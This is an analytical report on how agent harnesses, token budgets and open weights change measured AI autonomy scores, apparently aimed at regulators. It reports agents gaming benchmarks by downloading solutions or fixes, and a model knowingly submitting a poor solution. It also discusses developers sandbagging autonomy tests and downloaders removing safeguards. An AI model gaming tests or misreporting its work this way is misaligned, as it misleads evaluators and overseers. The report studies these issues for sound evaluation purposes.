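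In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks to measure how much the benefit of extra attempts depends on how the best one is chosen. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose raised the average score from 67.6% to 82.0%. If errors had been independent across attempts, the score would have exceeded 99%. When the model had to choose its own best attempt, the score rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%. In the best method, the model read its previous attempt and the test result before trying again, and it solved 87.1% of the tasks within five tries.

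The benchmark's tests are an unusually good check because they define what counts as success. A customer who orders new software rarely has a complete set of tests for it. Programmers can at least run the code and see whether it crashes, but someone who asks for a market analysis may have no comparable check. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly to hard academic questions. The gain over the first submission was 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates the gain, because it counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. Li and colleagues likewise found that many remaining failures came at the very end of a run, when the agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished.

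### Stored notes and teams of agents

When a long job exceeds the context window, summarizing the earlier conversation loses detail. A harness can instead keep the plan, the finished tasks and the lessons from past failures in files, and load only what the next step needs. A new instance of the agent can then continue the job with an almost empty context.

Wang and colleagues tested such notes on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public video games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The score, out of 100, reflects how far the agent gets and how few actions it uses compared with a person. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in Claude Code. In VISTA, an outside harness designed for these games, it scored 43.3 with the memory functions switched off and 59.3 when it could write and revise notes as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra gained much less, going from 21.1 to 25.9. Notes can also do harm, since a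 wrong conclusion in the file will mislead every later session that reads it.

Storing progress outside any one context window lets many agents work on the same project. In early 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) described the harness as a custom layer that kept the agents "from descending into chaos".

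In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which each had to lock while using it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a less restrictive system, but the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

The design that worked for Cursor gave agents different jobs. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each took one task and ignored everything else. At the end of each cycle, a "judge" agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh so that the agents wouldn't drift from the goal. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.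 So adding structure doesn't always help, and a job whose steps depend closely on one another has little work that can be split among agents.

Lin also describes converting part of Cursor's own software from one programming framework to another. The conversion ran for more than three weeks and passed the company's early automated checks, but still needed careful human review. These projects show that an outside harness can keep agents busy for weeks. They are weaker evidence of a harness gap, because Cursor didn't run the same projects in Codex or Claude Code, and lines of code measure activity better than success. The choice of model also mattered. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and hand back control. Such designs also don't stay exclusive to outside developers. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a comment on Lin's post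 of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Cursor's arrangement resembled the way Claude Code uses sub-agents.

### Specialised tools and XBOW's result with GPT-5

A general agent can do a lot with a command line, but it does some tasks better with specialized tools. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Wang and colleagues also let the agents write their own tools, including one that compares successive screens and one that marks routes. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 59.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 25.9 to 38.2. Terra had scored 4.6 in Codex. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialized tools add little on most command-line tasks, because a model can either solve them with a basic shell or can't solve them at all.

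In August 2025, the security company XBOW made a well-known claim about the benefits of specialised tools. Its platform looks for weaknesses in customers' computer systems with their permission. It gives the model tools designed for AI use, divides the work among specialised agents under a central coordinator, and checks each reported weakness with separate software. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the platform's performance more than doubled in some comparisons when GPT-5 replaced a combination of Anthropic's and Google's models.

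OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by de Moor and Ziegler, rates GPT-5 as comparable to its predecessor, o3, in cybersecurity and below the company's threshold for high risk. The model could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network exercises unaided. OpenAI added that these results were probably lower bounds, because a better harness might bring out more capability.

XBOW's figures measure the effect of changing the model, not the effect of its harness. When the company replaced older models with GPT-5 on the same platform, the pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and in a limited test on live systems the agent succeeded against nearly twice as many targets in the same time. If X stands for XBOW's harness, the company measured A(GPT-5, X, b) − A(older models, X, b). The effect of the harness would be A(GPT-5, X, b) − A(GPT-5, h₀, b), but nobody published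 both of those scores on the same tasks. OpenAI used different exercises, so subtracting its results from XBOW's would not isolate the harness's effect.

The two accounts suggest that a new model can look unremarkable in one harness and excel in another. De Moor and Ziegler had little success with o3 in their platform, while OpenAI rated GPT-5 and o3 about equal in its own tests. XBOW was promoting a product, chose the benchmark itself and tested models that are now more than a year old. Its result is a reason to test models in outside developers' harnesses, but it doesn't show how much those harnesses add.

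### Larger token budgets

An outside developer who pays for API use can let a model work far longer than a subscription allows. The harness has to support these longer runs, usually by summarising or storing earlier work, but most of the gain comes from the extra spending. In the notation for the harness gap, the developer has raised b above b₀.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lengthened the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly two hours to 14. Both horizons are measured at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. If a law set a threshold of eight hours at that success rate, whether these models crossed it would depend on the tester's token limit.

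Low token limits reduce performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task millions, and a week's work billions. On an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A subscription limit can therefore lower a product's measured time horizon even if the product handles short tasks perfectly.

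Larger token budgets are affordable, at least for single tasks. In AISI's earlier study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

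The gains vary by type of work. McFadyen and colleagues increased budgets beyond those typical of published tests, using the same simple harness throughout. The table gives the average improvement across six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
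| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The small gains in programming partly reflect starting token budgets that were already large. Models also stop finding new approaches before they use up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. AISI expects extra tokens to help most where an agent can test its own work and recover from mistakes, which again requires a good check.

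A budget can be spent on one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same budget across ten separate attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, assuming the right answer is always picked when one of the attempts finds it. On FrontierMath the gain was under three percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse because each short run ended before they had made enough progress.

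### Automated search over harness designs

People can now use automated search to design harnesses. A program, usually driven by an AI model, reads the records of failed runs, edits the harness, runs the tasks again and keeps the versions that score best.

AgentFlow, a research system from 2026, searches over designs for whole teams of agents, including their prompts, tools and lines of communication. Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a summary of that research, describes one search that used Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of command-line tasks. The pass rate rose from 35.2% to 84.3%. Repairs to basic tools and coordination added 28.8 percentage points, more than half of the gain. Specialist agents and retries added 15.8 points, and a final design that ran attempts in parallel and merged the results added 4.5.

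In the same research, pass rates on the 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses with the model held fixed, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). This roughly fourfold difference is between the worst and best harnesses, and a developer's own harness may not be near the bottom.

Searches for a better harness have produced smaller gains when the baseline is a shipped harness. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports an average lead of 4.66 percentage points over Codex with the same model, tools and limits per task. Its harness also cost less to run than the hand-built ones, though that comparison leaves out the cost of the search. Searching can take a lot of computing power. Riegler and colleagues put AgentFlow's largest search at 192 graphics processors for seven days.

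Some of the reported gains may not carry over to new work. A harness search that keeps whatever scores best on a set of tasks can find tricks that work only on those tasks. Wang and colleagues checked for this by running a search on 45 command-line tasks, using ten more to choose the best version, and testing it on 34 that the search had never seen. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. When they didn't separate the tasks this way, making several attempts worked better than searching for a new harness.

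In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to improve a bare harness that had little more than a command line. The best version, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on 448 unseen tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a harness built by people. Nearly all the models made their largest gains in searching for information. Sol's harness raised the score there from 11.7 to 44.5, but gained only 3.2 points on office work. Improvement tended to level off early, and later edits sometimes made the harness worse. The average gain on ordinary work would probably be smaller, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the harness makes a difference.

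The two findings are consistent if automated search mainly adds what the starting harness lacks. Wang and colleagues' search had little to add because a command line already covers most command-line tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues' bare harness lacked much of what online research requires. If this is right, a developer that passes an autonomy test by leaving out tools has weakened its product in the way that automated search can most easily reverse. It would be harder for an outsider to make up for the loss of a person's judgement or of any way for the agent to check its work.

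## How far measured scores change with the harness

When outsiders change the harness of a product sold today, the model's score usually moves by only a few percentage points, and often falls. The harness gap is the best score under an outside harness minus the score under the shipped one. A negative gap means the model scored lower under every outside harness tested than in the developer's own product.

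### METR's own harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. In Triframe, one sub-agent suggests a strategy before each action, several propose actions and several others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR hasn't tuned either harness to a particular company's models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so some readers suspected that METR's results understated what the models could do.

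In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To judge whether luck could explain the differences, it used the bootstrap. It repeatedly drew a new set of results at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, recalculated the time horizon under each harness, and counted how often each harness came out ahead.

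With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The Opus 4.5 result doesn't favor either harness, while the GPT-5 result weakly suggests that METR's Triframe is better. These percentages express confidence about which harness is ahead and don't measure the size of the gap.

Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR measured it again with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

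METR's main caveat is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, while METR's tasks give the agent no human input. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway, whereas a user might have sent it back. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at these tasks.

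OpenAI also had another model, GPT-5-Codex, that may work better in Codex than GPT-5 does. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. Even a smaller improvement could matter to a regulator, since doubling would raise the horizon from five hours to ten. Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found no major advantage for the product harnesses either. All these models are now about a year old or older.

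### Reruns as a yardstick

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most harness comparisons lack. The harnesses were Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. All seven models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported problem in an open-source project and automated tests check the repair. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with it, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

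On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, giving twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses. In eight of the twelve, the whole 90% margin of error for the difference in scores lay within five points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart.

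A total score can stay the same while individual results change, so Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, a different harness also changed 13%, and a different model changed 26%.

If 13% of 45 tasks, or about six, change result between two runs, and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the two scores will differ by at least four tasks, or nine points, about 22% of the time by chance. A nine-point gap on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence unless it appears again in a rerun.

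There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When responses hit the limit in 52 Claude Code runs, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, so 34 of its runs ended at the limit, and all but one of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the hardest 45 tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average difference of 14 points. On the larger set, the model's scores in these two harnesses were less than two points apart.

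Neither exception is a harness gap, because none of the harnesses compared came from the model's developer. Liu and Han tested only a few models in their developer's own harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of 391 easier tasks in Claude Code and 93.4% in the better outside harness, a gap of −1.7 points. On the hardest 45 tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness and about 22 in the best of the others. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

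The larger set gives the most precise results, but Liu and Han's source rates its tasks at under an hour of human work. An autonomy threshold would probably concern longer jobs. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, allowing two to twelve hours for each. They ran three models three times per task in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the harness from the model's own developer. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.5 points more in Codex than in the better of the two outside harnesses, and Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.9 points more in Kimi's own. When only the best of the three runs counted, no model's scores differed by more than 3.5 points across harnesses. The harness mainly affected how consistently a model reached its best result.

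### Studies with larger spreads

Other researchers have found much wider ranges. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran up to ten models in seven harnesses on 300 workplace tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a code repository. A run earns partial credit for each part it completes and scores zero if it breaks a safety rule. Of the 300 tasks, 274 are general and 26 are "multimodal", meaning they involve images or other material besides text.

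On the general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in Codex and 73.1 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, a difference of 3.3 points. On the multimodal tasks, it scored 68.8 in Codex and 60.7 in OpenClaw. The best outside harness on those tasks was Claude Code at 68.4, 0.4 points below Codex. Whether an outside harness beat Codex depended on the kind of task, even with the same model and the same version of Codex.

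Average scores may also understate the gap in autonomy, because a job that is 80% complete still needs a person to finish it. On the general tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol earned full credit in 24.8% of runs in Codex and 31.0% in OpenClaw. OpenAI's smaller Terra and Luna models also completed more tasks in OpenClaw, by 8.0 and 4.8 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run per task, but the direction was the same for all three models. This is some of the better evidence that a model can finish more work in an outside harness than in a major developer's own product. OpenClaw also cost less to run with each of the three models.

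The widest ranges in Harness-Bench belong to other companies' models. Kimi K3 scored 28.1 on the multimodal tasks in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, a spread of 44.6 points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 on the general tasks in Goose, another open-source harness, and 65.1 in OpenCode. These ranges show how badly a capable model can perform in a harness that doesn't suit it. They don't show whether an outside harness can beat the developer's shipped product, because neither model's developer made any of the seven harnesses.

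*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that involve several languages, such as drafting a report in one language from documents in others. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code and 80.5 in Hermes, the best outside harness, a gap of −11.8. GPT-5.5 scored 80.8 in Codex and 83.7 in Hermes, a gap of +2.9. The main score, "Pass@1", normally means a single attempt, but here it is the best of up to three complete runs. This raises the scores somewhat and makes the size of each gap depend partly on which harness had a lucky run.

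*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several more large differences, some from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through common harnesses. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, which is built for programming, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Neither harness was built by the developers of these models, so these comparisons, too, are between outside harnesses.

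On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a shipped product. If SEAL is the only outside harness counted, the gap (outside score minus product score) is −9.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues took both scores from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

The original SWE-bench Pro tasks also had many faults. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731. They then ran three open-weight models in three outside harnesses on the corrected set. The best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points with GLM-5.3, 1.7 with Kimi K3 and 7.5 with Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference.

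Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. In Liu and Han's results, however, a new model changed twice as many outcomes as a new harness. Either factor looks decisive when the comparison includes one poor option, whether a weak model or a harness that a model can't use properly. A regulator doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the harness gap depends only on the shipped harness and the best outside one.

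### Products and outside harnesses on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its leaderboard lists several models in more than one harness. For version 2.1, the benchmark's own team ran the evaluations and compared companies' products with Terminus 2, a harness the team maintains. According to Terminal-Bench, five of six models scored higher in the company's product. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. That 8.1-point gap is larger than the margins of error, which are below three points on each score.

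Terminal-Bench 2.0 was open to submissions and showed larger differences between harnesses. Daniel Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, a blog post, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in ForgeCode, an outside harness. If that 23.8-point gap were reliable, testing in the shipped product would have badly understated what the model could do.

There are two reasons to distrust it. One is that, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, ForgeCode's agent in several cases downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file of notes it writes for itself at the start. The benchmark's team changed the scores of those runs to zero. It also removed two other outside harnesses from the leaderboard, one because it had encrypted solutions stored in its program and the other because it had uploaded the benchmark's tests during setup.

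The other reason is that some of the tasks were faulty. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 for version 2.1. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that after the repairs, Opus 4.6's score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2. Terminus 2 had been 4.9 points ahead of Claude Code and was now 6.3 points behind, although the model was the same.

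Some outside harnesses may have had a small, legitimate lead over the developer's own on version 2.0. The archived top ten in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.5 at 84.7% in the outside harness NexAU-AHE, 83.1% in Capy, also an outside harness, and 82.2% in OpenAI's Codex, but the margins of error overlap.

### The sign of each gap

The table shows the score gap wherever results are published for both the developer's own harness and an outside one. It also includes results from Microsoft's *Bug Fixing*, which compares Claude Code with GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns, on repairs to business software. It leaves out Terminal-Bench 2.0 because of the faulty tasks. A plus sign means the best outside harness scored higher than the developer's own.

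| Tasks | Outside harnesses tried | Gap by model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, leaderboard | 1 | GPT-5.5 −5.2; Opus 4.8 −4.3; Opus 4.7 −3.6; Fable 5 −2.7; Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.4; Gemini 3 Pro +8.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, other models | 1 | GPT-5.4 mini −29.2; GPT-5.4 −22.5; GPT-5.3-Codex −10.6; Sonnet 4.6 −7.0; Opus 4.6 −6.3; Gemini 3 Flash −2.7 |
| Harness-Bench, general | 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna +2.2; Terra +2.9; Sol +3.3 |
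| Harness-Bench, multimodal | 6 | GPT-5.6 Terra −2.9; Sol −0.4; Luna +1.5 |
| PolyWorkBench | 3 | Opus 4.8 −11.8; Opus 4.7 +0.3; GPT-5.5 +2.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro, original tasks | 1 | Opus 4.5 −9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, easier tasks | 2 | Opus 5.5 −1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest | 2 or 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash +2.2; Opus 5.5 +3.7 |
| Repairs to business software | 1 | Opus 4.7 −2.0; Opus 4.6 +1.2 |
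| Long AI research tasks | 2 | Kimi-K2.7-Code −0.9; GPT-5.5 −0.5 |

Of these 29 gaps, 20 are within five points of zero and 19 are negative. Gemini 3 Pro has the only positive gap above five points, though the full-credit results for OpenClaw would add two more. The benchmarks use different scales and several models appear more than once, so the counts are a rough summary, not an estimate of the next product's gap.

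Positive gaps are more common where researchers tried several outside harnesses. Trying more harnesses raises the chance of finding a better one, but also of getting a high score by luck. Most rows with a single outside harness use one designed as a neutral standard rather than to compete with the product. A negative gap in those rows shows that the product beats a plain harness, but a more determined outsider might still beat the product.

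### Why the studies disagree

Most published comparisons use a single run of each combination, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement. Liu and Han cite research in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. In their own first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

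Tests with fewer tasks can reliably detect only larger gaps. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of five points about four times in five. Harness-Bench has 26 multimodal tasks and PolyWorkBench has 67. Terminal-Bench runs each task five times, which helps, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in Gemini CLI and Terminus 2 still varies, at −0.4, −0.2 and +3.6 points in three published pairs.

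Faulty connections between a harness and a benchmark can produce much larger errors. A harness needs an adapter, code that passes it the benchmark's tasks and returns its answers. Liu and Han describe a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Dan and colleagues had to modify some task environments before two of their three harnesses would install. A faulty adapter makes the gap between the shipped harness and an outside one look too large if it belongs to the shipped harness, and too small if it belongs to the outside one.

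Real differences remain after these corrections, and many come from how well a model and a harness fit together. Yao and colleagues traced part of Qwen3.8-27B's collapse in Goose to the lack of a file-reading tool, which OpenCode has. In the runs they inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly all to read a file. Other models in Goose read text files through the command line, but Qwen often failed to adapt. Nanobot's memory management sometimes deleted a tool's output before DeepSeek-V4-Flash had seen it.

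A model tends to fit its developer's shipped harness best, because the developer can train the model in it. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Such training may explain why Opus 4.8 did so much better on PolyWorkBench in Claude Code than in any other harness, although Li, Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Claude Opus 5.5 shows no comparable drop on SWE-bench Verified, so a company's models don't always depend on its own harness.

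Time and token limits can also turn a difference in speed into a difference in score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. The models could do the work in Terminus 2, but more slowly. An outsider with enough time would therefore lose little by switching, and the large negative gaps for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini reflect the time limit more than the best result available outside Codex.

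Token use varies even more than speed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rate varied by no more than eight points across harnesses, but one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens as another per task solved. Two harnesses that score the same with unlimited tokens could score very differently under a subscription's cap. Product harnesses may also set how long a model reasons before it acts. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, testers can't always see or correct this setting, so a comparison that appears to change only the harness may also change how much computation the model uses.

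The kind of task also matters, as the reversal between Codex and OpenClaw shows. Command-line tools are enough for many software repairs, so most harnesses give the model what it needs. Office tasks involve more file types and more separate deliverables. Yao and colleagues found that agents often made the main decision correctly but missed full credit because they left out a supporting document or a required reference. A harness that tracks unfinished requirements can help more with these tasks.

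Outsiders can tune a harness to a benchmark without breaking any rules. Li, Yang and colleagues had a program improve a harness for the model LongCat-2.0 over four rounds, using three tasks. Average scores rose by 12 points out of 100 on those tasks and by six points on other tasks of the same kind, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of work. Part of the top entries' lead on a public leaderboard may come from this sort of tuning, and a customer with different work wouldn't benefit from it.

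### What a gap of a few points means for a threshold

Most of these studies report the share of tasks passed, while the invented law in the first section limits the time horizon to eight hours, but a gain in one can be roughly converted into a gain in the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product has a 50% time horizon of five hours and that its success rate falls by ten points each time task length doubles. If an outside harness adds five points at every length, that offsets half a doubling, so the time horizon grows by a factor of √2 to about 7.1 hours, still under the limit. A gain of about seven points would take the model over it.

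On those assumptions, the typical gap matters only for products already close to the threshold. A regulator that knew a developer had built the best harness it could might reasonably accept a score of two or three hours as evidence that the model would stay below eight hours in ordinary outside harnesses with a similar budget. A score of six hours would be weaker evidence, because a gap of a little over four points would be enough to bring it to eight. The conversion also assumes that a better harness adds the same gain at every task length. A harness that recovers better from mistakes may add little on short tasks and much more on long ones, and few of the studies include jobs that take a person a full day.

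Large positive gaps are rare in this evidence, but the regulator couldn't tell in advance which products have them. Gemini 3 Pro gained eight points in Terminus 2, while its successor gained almost nothing. Knowing the developer isn't enough to predict the gap either, because a company can ship several harnesses for one model. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on a test of building financial models. If the regulator tested Astra only in ChatGPT, it would miss the higher score from a harness that OpenAI itself sells.

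The harness's effect on scores is hardest to judge for the newest models. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 table in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists each of them in a single harness, such as Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Readers can use the table to compare the products, but not to work out how much any model's score would change in a different harness.

A more serious limit is that the developers in these studies wanted their harnesses to perform well. They built Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to compete for customers, and no autonomy threshold gave them a reason to make the harnesses weaker. The small gaps found under those conditions don't show how large the gap would be if a developer wanted a low score.

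In a small experiment, Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest problems in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, in Claude Code without the command line, and in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Each time, the model solved within one problem of its usual number. A strong model can apparently work around the loss of one tool, so a developer that wanted its model to fail these tasks would have to do more than remove one.

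Harnesses have lowered scores far more by accident. Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, and another agent lost 54 points because of an incomplete adapter. In both cases, the same model did well once it had a suitable harness or a working connection. A developer that deliberately built in such faults could bring its product's score far below the threshold, and an outsider could undo them by switching to an ordinary open-source harness.

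## Why open-weight models have no fixed configuration to test

A company that hosts its model can give a tester a product with known software and limits. If it publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters) instead, other people supply the harness and the token budget. In the notation of the first section, the weights fix m but not h₀ or b₀.

Kimi K3 is a current example. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched the model in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot offers it both as a download and through several of its own products.

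### Four meanings of "shipped"

A rule that tells inspectors to test Kimi K3 "as shipped" could refer to any of four things.

| What counts as shipped | What the tester runs | What the tester still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The bare weights | The parameter files | Everything else, including whether to add a harness |
| The recommended settings | The weights at maximum reasoning effort, with a context window of up to a million tokens | Harness, tools and token budget |
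| The developer's harness | The weights in Kimi Code, Moonshot's command-line agent | Hardware and token budget |
| The hosted service | A Moonshot product on an ordinary customer account | Which product and which plan |

The bare weights would score zero for autonomy because no software would carry out the model's tool calls. A regulator who took "shipped" literally would therefore pass every open-weight model.

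Evaluators often use the developer's recommended settings. For *AgentCompass* (2026), researchers ran open-weight models on their own servers with the official settings and tested them on programming tasks in two outside harnesses. But the settings don't determine the harness, and the choice of harness can change scores a great deal. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 11% on one set of command-line tasks in two outside harnesses and 29% in another.

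Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, recommends Kimi Code as the harness, but several of the scores Moonshot publishes for K3 come from tests run in Anthropic's Claude Code. On Moonshot's in-house programming benchmark, K3 scored 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Claude Code.

The hosted service also comes in several forms. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists a website, a desktop app for office work, Kimi Code and an API. Other companies can host the same weights, and NVIDIA lists K3 on its own platform. If the rule lets the developer choose which of these counts as the shipped product, a developer near the threshold has a reason to pick the one with the lowest score.

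### What a downloader can change

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in any harness, as an API customer can. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become very unstable if the harness doesn't return all the model's earlier reasoning to it. That instability could spoil a careless test, but a competent programmer can follow the instructions.

The token budget has no subscription limit and depends on what hardware the downloader can afford. This is a real constraint for K3, which Moonshot recommends running on 64 or more AI chips. Smaller models need much less hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on systems with 16 gigabytes.

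The downloader also controls the safety limits. Moonshot says K3's training on long, difficult tasks has made it prone to "excessive proactiveness", so it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or an instructions file, but the person running the agent can leave them out. The download doesn't include the hosted service's filters, and further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

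Finally, the downloader can change the weights. Moonshot AI permits this in K3's licence, subject to some conditions. A licence can give the company grounds to sue, but it doesn't stop the software from running.

### No recall and no usage records

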